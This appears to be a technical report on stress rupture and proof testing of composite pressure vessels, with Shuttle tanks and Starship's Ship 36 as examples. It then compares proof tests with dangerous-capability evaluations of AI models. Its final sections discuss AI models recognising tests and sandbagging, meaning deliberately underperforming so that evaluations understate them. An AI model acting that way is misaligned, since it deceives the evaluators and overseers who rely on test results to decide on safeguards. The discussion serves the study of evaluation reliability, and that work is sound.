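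One way to guard against such uncertainty is to keep a few similar tanks on the ground at a higher stress, as "fleet leaders" that should fail before the tanks in service. Murthy and Phoenix calculated how likely ten fleet leaders would be to reveal a manufacturing error that had greatly increased the risk of failure. They set the stress so that sound fleet leaders had only a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. Kevlar fleet leaders would then reveal the error 96% of the time, but carbon ones only 31%. Raising the stress on the carbon tanks increased this to 84%, but also increased the chance of a false alarm to 14%.

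### The Space Shuttle's ageing tanks

The Shuttle's designers assumed that stress rupture was not a credible risk and certified the tanks for ten years. *Material Issues in Space Shuttle Composite Overwrapped Pressure Vessels* (Sutter, Jensen and colleagues) reports that the contractor Rockwell ran three tests in 1988 to extend the certification to 20 years. NASA reviewers later judged these tests too insensitive to detect ageing in the winding. The next recertification, due in 1998, did not take place.

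After the loss of Columbia in 2003, NASA reassessed the risk, and in 2005 engineers estimated that the flights up to and including Columbia's last had together carried a one-in-five chance of a catastrophic tank failure. Much of the concern was about the largest tanks, which were 40 inches across. Two of them had burst at lower pressures than results from smaller tanks had suggested, which put the stress ratio in some of the tanks in service at 64%. According to Kezirian and colleagues, the fibres in one tank were about 20% weaker than expected, enough to shorten its life by a factor of 242. NASA had been running Kevlar fleet leaders since before the first flight, but their stress ratios turned out to be lower than those of the largest tanks, whose failures they were meant to precede.

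Replacing all the tanks was impractical. The makers had built the pods for the manoeuvring engines around their helium tanks, so workers would have had to cut into the structure to get them out. NASA replaced the two riskiest tanks, which were easier to reach, and reduced the load on the rest:

- Crews filled the tanks in two stages and let them cool in between, because filling heats the gas and warm Kevlar fails sooner.
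- They began filling five days before launch, instead of up to twelve.
- They limited tests between flights to 80% of the launch load.
- On most flights they filled the manoeuvring engines' helium tanks to 4,450 psi instead of 4,875. This 9% cut reduced the risk per mission to about a third.

All the tanks had passed their original proof tests, but the maker had also recorded how much each one permanently swelled. Greater swelling suggested that the fibres next to the liner carried more stress than those outside. Of the two large tanks that engineers burst, the one that had swollen by 336 cubic inches failed at 7,667 psi, and the one that had swollen by 256 cubic inches failed at 8,010 psi. The team used these results to estimate a stress ratio for each large tank still flying.

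It also had to correct decades of laboratory data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had held small Kevlar tanks and strands under load for years, but the tanks were wound with fibre from eight spools that differed in strength. In one spool, half the fibres had twice the normal cross-section. Staff had also topped up some tanks when winter cold lowered the pressure, so those tanks were overloaded in summer. Every correction raised the estimated reliability of the Shuttle's tanks. The corrections had good physical reasons, but the programme needed a favourable answer to keep flying, so independent evidence was important.

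NASA could spare only one flown tank for a test. Engineers held it at its maximum operating pressure in unusually warm conditions to speed up stress rupture, and it lasted 10 to 100 times as long as they had first estimated. This suggested the model was conservative, although a single tank is little evidence of how much tanks vary. The team estimated a 99.8% chance that no tank would fail on any of the remaining flights from 2007 onward. The last three missions flew with full helium loads again.

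### What a proof test does to the survivors

A proof test breaks weak tanks, but it may also shorten the life of those that pass. Engineers can estimate by how much with the traditional model, adding up the damage done at each stress much as they do for fatigue in metals. For Kevlar, a minute at 1.5 times the operating stress counts as about 12 days at the operating stress (1.5^24, or about 17,000, minutes), and an hour counts as almost two years.

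The test also does little to screen out the ordinary variation between Kevlar tanks. According to the model, a tank with an operating stress ratio of 50% has less than a one-in-100-million chance of breaking during that minute. A badly made tank might well break, but the test uses up a little of a sound tank's life and reveals almost nothing about stress rupture.

In the same calculation for carbon, using the values in the table, a minute at 1.25 times the operating stress counts as about 800,000 years of service. Yet the risk over the next ten years falls by a factor of about 20,000, because in this model carbon failures come early and the test has already taken the tank past the dangerous period. "Using up life" is therefore a misleading description for carbon tanks. Numbers this large are also a sign that engineers have to extrapolate the model far to cover normal service.

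Engineers have still avoided relying on proof tests to prevent stress rupture because they worry that the test weakens the tanks that survive it. *Composite Stress Rupture* proposes a model based on gradual loss of strength, which includes some loss from the proof load but puts most of the loss late in a tank's life. In *Proof Test Screening as a Mitigation Against Stress Rupture Failure*, Parker and Prosser (2026) compared the breaking strength of carbon specimens that had and had not been through a long overload to see whether any loss was measurable.

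| | Strands | Small tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Overload, as a multiple of operating load | about 1.6 to 1.8 | 1.33 to 1.6 |
| Time under overload | one week | 15 hours to 4.5 years |
| Broken without the overload | 85 | 66 |
| Survived the overload, then broken | 155 | 44 |
| Difference in strength | none detected | none detected |

These loads were much more severe than a normal proof test, which for such tanks is a brief load of 1.25 to 1.5 times the operating pressure. Parker and Prosser argue that an overload does only the damage that a burst test would have done by the time it reached the same pressure. Acoustic measurements support this, because these tanks are about as quiet when reloaded as metal ones (the Kaiser effect). Parker and Prosser also point out that if a proof test did weaken tanks, it could not protect against an ordinary burst either.

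Both experiments have weaknesses. All the small tanks had already been through a normal proof test, so the comparison shows only that further overloading did no measurable harm. The strands had never carried a load before, but earlier NASA work found that strands did not behave like tanks made from the same fibre and resin. The overload also broke 48 strands during the week. Leaving these weaker strands out of the average would raise it, which could hide a small loss of strength in the survivors. A large loss still seems unlikely, because both kinds of specimen gave the same result.

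Parker and Prosser propose a simple check based on how much the winding stretches. Engineers measure the strain during the proof test, then hold the tank at operating pressure for a short time and extrapolate the slow stretching to the end of the tank's planned life. If the final strain stays well below the strain in the proof test, the fibres will never carry more stress than they have already survived. A proof test at 1.25 times the operating pressure should stretch the winding about 25% more than normal operation does. In the small tanks, the cautious estimate for ten years of slow stretching was 5.4%, giving a safety factor of 4.6 against that 25% margin.

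This is a better argument than extrapolating from tanks that failed at extreme pressures, because engineers can take the measurements on the tanks that will fly. Driscoll (2024), in *Advances in Stress Rupture Modeling*, also reports that NASA's carbon strand data contradict the accepted theory of stress rupture. The check still depends on extrapolating over time, and a new design would need its own measurements. The check applies only if the tank operates in conditions like the test's, since heat or radiation could weaken the material. It also doesn't apply to Kevlar, whose fibres can lose strength even if their stress never exceeds the test value.

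For a sound carbon tank in familiar conditions, a proof test may therefore be good evidence against stress rupture. But something could still damage the tank after the test.

### Rules for the winding and the liner

The main American standard for these tanks in spacecraft, AIAA S-081B, allows a burst pressure as low as 1.5 times the highest expected operating pressure. If fibre stress rises in proportion to pressure, the stress ratio is about 67%. According to the traditional model, a Kevlar tank held continuously at that ratio would almost certainly burst within ten years. For carbon, the risk is between 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 46, depending on which of Murthy and Phoenix's two sets of values is right. A burst factor is not enough on its own, so spacecraft programmes often require a separate analysis to show that the chance of stress rupture is acceptably low. Adding fibre or lowering the operating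 pressure reduces the stress ratio.

The rules for cracks apply to the metal parts, which are the liner and the bosses (the thick fittings where pipes attach). A proof test could in principle screen out cracks in these parts, but Goyal and colleagues report that the ban on using it to verify safe life covers COPVs as well as metal vessels. Engineers instead rely on inspection and the usual life factor of 4. NASA guidelines issued in 2025 require analysts to assume that the crack is in the worst place and direction, and to count a leak as a failure.

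The calculated life of the liner also depends on the shape of the crack. In *Some Observations on Damage Tolerance Analyses in Pressure Vessels*, Raju, Dawicke and Hampton calculated that, for eddy current and ultrasonic inspection, the shortest life could come from a crack shape between the two given in NASA's inspection standard. An analyst who checks only those two shapes may therefore overestimate the liner's life.

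The winding can also fail while the liner is sound. The Shuttle's designers pressurised 20 tanks repeatedly to show that a crack in the liner would leak before the tank burst. This behaviour gave no protection against stress rupture, in which the winding fails first.

For other composite parts, engineers often inspect before and after the proof test and then protect the part from impacts. Goyal and colleagues describe a component glued to the wall of a structure. Inspectors found a flaw before the proof test, and it was slightly larger afterwards. Engineers reinforced the joint with a fastener and repeated the test, and the flaw did not grow. They then reviewed everything that might damage the part later and, although they found no remaining threat, wrote a plan to prevent impacts.

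### Ship 36 and damage after the test

On 18 June 2025 SpaceX was loading propellant into Ship 36, a Starship upper stage, for a test of its six engines. At 11:01 p.m. local time, an explosion began in the payload bay near the top of the ship. Seconds later the propellant ignited and tore the ship apart. Ship 36 had already passed two proof tests with very cold liquid, according to NASASpaceflight (2025).

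Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, wrote the next day that a nitrogen COPV in the payload bay seemed to have failed below its proof pressure. He called the finding preliminary and said that, if confirmed, this would be the first such failure of that design (SpacePolicyOnline, *On-Pad Explosion Deals Another Setback to Starship*, 2025). SpaceX added that Starship's COPVs had nothing in common with those on its Falcon rockets (Spaceflight Now, *Next Starship explodes on test stand*, 2025).

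If the bottle had passed its own proof test, it had once held more pressure than the pressure that broke it, so it must have weakened since. Stress rupture could in principle cause this, but SpaceX later investigated and blamed "undetectable or under-screened damage". In response, the company lowered the bottles' operating pressure, added covers to protect them during assembly, and introduced new inspections and tests, including a non-destructive check for internal damage (Dinner, 2025, *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures*).

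SpaceX's wording does not show when the damage happened. A bottle might have passed its proof test with a hidden flaw that later got worse, or someone might have struck it after the test. The covers suggest SpaceX was at least concerned about damage during assembly.

Suppose a bottle would burst at 1.5 times its operating pressure and passes a proof test at 1.25 times. If a knock then removes 35% of its strength, its burst pressure falls to 0.98 times the operating pressure, so it will burst the next time someone fills it. Lowering the operating pressure by 10% would save this bottle, but not one that had lost more than 40% of its strength. Repeating the proof test after the knock would break any bottle that had lost more than about 17%.

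Damage and stress rupture can also act together. If a knock removes 20% of a tank's strength, a stress ratio of 50% becomes 62.5%. Under the traditional model, that increase shortens the life of a Kevlar tank about 200-fold, so the tank might hold at first and burst days or months later. Investigators would then have to work out how much the knock and the time under load each contributed. The published account of Ship 36 mentions only damage. In 2026 Parker and Prosser wrote that COPVs had failed catastrophically in operational space vehicles, but that nobody had documented stress rupture as the cause.

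Not all damage is so serious. In tests for the International Space Station, NASA deliberately struck several carbon-fibre tanks and then held them slightly above normal operating loads. None had failed after more than nine years, according to Murthy and Phoenix. But it is hard to tell a harmless mark from a dangerous one, especially when the broken fibres are inside the winding.

The safest time to repeat a proof test is before installation, when a bursting bottle can't destroy a rocket. SpaceX's new test stand for bottles allows this. But workers can damage the bottle while fitting it into the rocket, and the earlier test cannot reveal this or any later damage. After the test, the bottle's safety depends on covers, careful handling, inspection and a low enough operating pressure.

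## Capability tests of AI models: how far the comparison holds

A knock after the proof test can leave a gas bottle weaker than the test showed. Similarly, an AI model can be more capable than its tests showed, even if the model has not changed. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. People can then get better results from the same weights by writing better instructions or connecting the model to better software.

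AI developers test new models for dangerous abilities, and a low result is one of their grounds for releasing a model with ordinary safeguards. The comparison between these tests and proof tests is original to this report, as are the calculations that apply proof-test arithmetic to AI.

### How a capability assessment works

A developer first defines a capability threshold, an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of 12 companies, reports that most of their policies set such thresholds and compare them with test results. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons.

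Evaluators set tasks that stand in for parts of the work of building a weapon, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, because they can't let someone build one as a test. They try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. They may let the model reason step by step before it answers, give it tools, train it further on a few examples (fine-tuning), or let it try many times and keep the best answer.

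These choices can change the result a great deal. If a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A model can seem weak to an evaluator who allows one attempt but be strong for a user who can recognise a correct answer and is willing to try 20 times. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as repeated attempts or step-by-step reasoning, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating a model was low.

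If a model stays well below every threshold, the developer concludes that its existing safeguards are enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed this conclusion when a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

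### What a low result shows

A low result on a capability test, like a passed proof test, holds only for the day and conditions of the test. It shows that the model did not reach the threshold on that date with the tools, attempts and effort the evaluators used.

A passed proof test puts an upper limit on crack size, but a capability assessment gives only a lower limit on ability, because a model that fails a task might have solved it with a better prompt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

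In this respect a capability assessment is more like an ultrasonic inspection than a proof test, because it can miss a skill the model has, just as an inspection can miss a crack. An AI counterpart of the PISC trials, which used planted flaws, would be to train models to hide a known skill and count how often evaluators get the models to show it.

A developer can treat a low test result as an upper limit on a model's capability only by assuming that later users will not elicit much more from the model than the evaluators did. If they do, the limit does not hold, just as passing a proof test in warm water does not show that a vessel can withstand the same pressure in the cold, when its steel may be more brittle.

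### What prompts a new assessment

Three of the largest developers have published rules for when they reassess. Companies can follow a European Union code of practice to comply with the EU's AI Act, and the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers the most capable models. Companies may show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The table also includes Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026).

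| Framework | What prompts a new assessment | Margin below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three to six months since the last risk report, or a model that is significantly more capable or riskier than those already analysed | No fixed size |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent, or a major change in how people can use an existing model | No fixed size |
| Google | The first external release of a new model, or a meaningful rise in capability | An alert level below the critical level |
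| *Safety and Security Chapter* | Points that the developer sets by time, training compute, stage of development or access | A safety margin that the developer chooses |

The developers' own rules now rely less on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, than the law does. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, though its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models covered by the AI Act does.

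Google's alert level comes closest to the logic of a proof test. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the alert was meant to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. An engineer chooses a screened crack size in much the same way. Google DeepMind (2025) still describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its process and applies some safeguards before a model reaches the critical level.

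Anthropic once set numbers for both the margin and the interval. Its 2023 policy used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A model was supposed to pass the tests only if it would take at least six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold, and a new assessment was due after a fourfold increase. Sixfold growth is about 2.6 doublings and fourfold growth is 2, so the policy had a life factor of about 1.3, compared with 2 for the Air Force handbook's steel vessel.

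Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. It had also found that one set of tests was not designed to establish the buffer. The fourfold trigger lasted longer, but the current policy does not include it.

Anthropic originally reassessed its models every three months, and once finished three days late. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one left its teams too little time to improve the tests. That reason is sensible, since a rushed test can miss more, but it doesn't take into account how fast a model's abilities might grow.

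### Getting more from the same weights

An early attempt to measure growth after training is Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published improvements of five kinds:

- tools, such as a web browser
- better prompts
- agent software that runs a model through many steps
- ways of choosing the best of several answers
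- new training data for fine-tuning

The improvements were compared by how much extra training compute would have raised performance by the same amount. Most matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

A fivefold gain would have left room for only a further 1.2-fold increase within Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, and a twentyfold gain would have far exceeded the buffer. This calculation is rough because each improvement helps with some tasks more than others, and a gain on an ordinary benchmark may not carry over to a dangerous task.

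Newer results from the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 show how much the software around a model can matter. The benchmark consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The software that connects a model to a game is called a harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves.

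OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of two settings on the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed long conversations so that they would still fit in its context window. In one of the games, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. With both settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

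In September, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported scores for a later model in both kinds of harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It also varied how much reasoning the model did.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, cost $48,090 | 98.4%, cost $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, cost $40,705 | 99.9%, cost $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, cost $37,317 | 98.4%, cost $18,147 |
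| Maximum | 62.7%, cost $26,098 | 98.6%, cost $17,332 |

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra still scored higher in the adapted setup (100%) than in the standard one (70.3%), according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its best score in the standard setup was less than 8 points above the older model's, while changing the harness had raised the older model's best score by 37 points.

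*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the high September score to the software. But according to ARC Prize, the adapted harness only lets the model reuse its own earlier work. The model had the ability to solve the puzzles in both setups, and the standard one brought out less of it.

ARC-AGI-3 does not test for dangerous capabilities. But if a developer had set a threshold of 80% on a test that behaved the same way, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored well below it in one setup and at the top of the scale in the other.

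### The proof-test argument, step by step

| Step for a vessel | Counterpart for a model | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | Testing with more effort and better tools than later users will have | Only in part, and with no equivalent of a test factor |
| Screened size | The greatest ability a model could have and still stay below the threshold in the test | No, although developers have measured the gap between particular setups |
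| Critical size | The capability threshold | Mostly defined in words |
| Growth law | How fast ability rises with better tools and new models | Past gains, but no reliable rule for future ones |
| Retest interval | The time or change that prompts a new assessment | It exists, but developers do not calculate it from a growth law |

Some capability tests are harsher than normal use, just as a proof test loads a vessel beyond its working pressure. OpenAI aims to test a version of its model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, unlike the public version. For a dangerous ability, however, the relevant comparison is with the most determined user. When Anthropic dropped its fixed buffer in 2024, it required its tests to match the effort expected of potential adversaries. This is like testing a vessel at a factor of 1.0, which shows that it can hold its working pressure today but guarantees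 no margin for crack growth.

It is also hard to tell which of two capability tests is more severe. In a pressure vessel, raising the pressure always raises the stress intensity K for a given crack and temperature. But when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, it spent two and a half times as much in the standard harness as in another and got a far lower score. So an evaluator can't assume that a more expensive test will find everything a cheaper one would.

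Engineers calculate the screened size, the largest crack that could have survived the test, from the test stress and the toughness. To set a similar limit on an AI model's capability, an evaluator would need a formula that converts a score in one setup into the best score in any setup. The ARC-AGI-3 results make such a formula look unlikely, because the gap between the two harnesses was 60 points at medium effort and 36 at maximum, with the same weights and benchmark.

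**Critical size.** A laboratory can measure toughness on a small specimen, but no safe equivalent test exists for how much help a would-be attacker needs. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more precise than most. One way to cross it is for AI progress to run at twice its normal rate, plausibly in part because research has been automated. But Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that it has been hard to apply. A vessel's critical crack size can change too, but the engineer can recalculate it.

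**Growth law.** The research threshold itself concerns the rate of growth. In an example in Anthropic's policy, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. The old sixfold buffer would last about ten months at the normal rate and five months at the doubled rate, which is shorter than the six months that can pass between Anthropic's risk reports.

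A crack also grows faster as it lengthens, but engineers can calculate the rate with the Paris law. AI developers have trouble seeing an acceleration even after it begins. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. In the first, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, it added that this had already happened.

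On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The evaluator METR had reviewed the relevant part of the company's August risk report and calculated that the private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2, a difference well within the likely error of such an estimate. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

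Basing the decision on a forecast was reasonable. A tank's guaranteed life is also a forecast, but outsiders can check the crack growth rates behind it. Zinner points out that Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check them.

Without a growth law, there is no guaranteed life from which to calculate a retest interval. Three to six months may be short enough, but no calculation supports it.

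### What speaks for the comparison

Proof tests were useful long before anyone could use them to calculate a vessel's remaining life. A capability assessment can likewise be useful without giving a precise prediction. If a model reaches a threshold even in a mediocre test, the developer learns something important before release.

The comparison also holds for how long a result stays valid. Each Anthropic risk report describes the company's models as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Under the EU code, developers should choose a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability. The first allowance corresponds to crack growth, and the second to a test in which the steel was tougher than it will be in service.

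In some ways models are easier to retest than vessels. Running a test does not change a model's stored weights, so evaluators can repeat it as often as they like without the damage that an overload can do to a cracked pipe. The weights also do not deteriorate with time, the way a Kevlar tank does as it approaches stress rupture under a steady load. When a better harness appears, the developer can test the same model again. Doing this for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost less than $20,000.

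### Where it breaks down

A crack usually has to grow through every size between the screened and the critical one, which takes time, so periodic retests can catch it on the way. A model's performance, by contrast, can jump. With two changes of setting, the best known result on one puzzle game went from a single level to all six, and tests every few months could easily have missed any stage in between. Training can also produce jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

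The same list includes the concern that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that recognises a test might behave differently than in real use. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company is studying a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Mowshowitz warns users of GPT-6.2 Astra to watch for sandbagging.

An AI model might hold back when it recognises a test, and nothing in a proof test corresponds to this. A crack responds to stress the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and an inspector who misses one by chance may find it next time. If a model holds back whenever it recognises a test, repeating the test will produce the same low score, and that consistency could make the evaluators more confident in a wrong conclusion. They would need other evidence, such as records of what the model does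 in ordinary work.

The developer may also lose control over how people use the model. The owner of a vessel with a doubtful weld can lower the working pressure, and a company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict access or withdraw the model when someone finds a way to make it more capable. If the company has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can add tools to their own copy or fine-tune it. Davidson and colleagues warn that such improvements may be hard to govern because a wide range of people can make them. A later assessment might reveal the danger, but the company could not recall the copies. The assessment before release therefore has to allow for every improvement that anyone will make afterwards, which is far more than engineers expect a proof test to cover.
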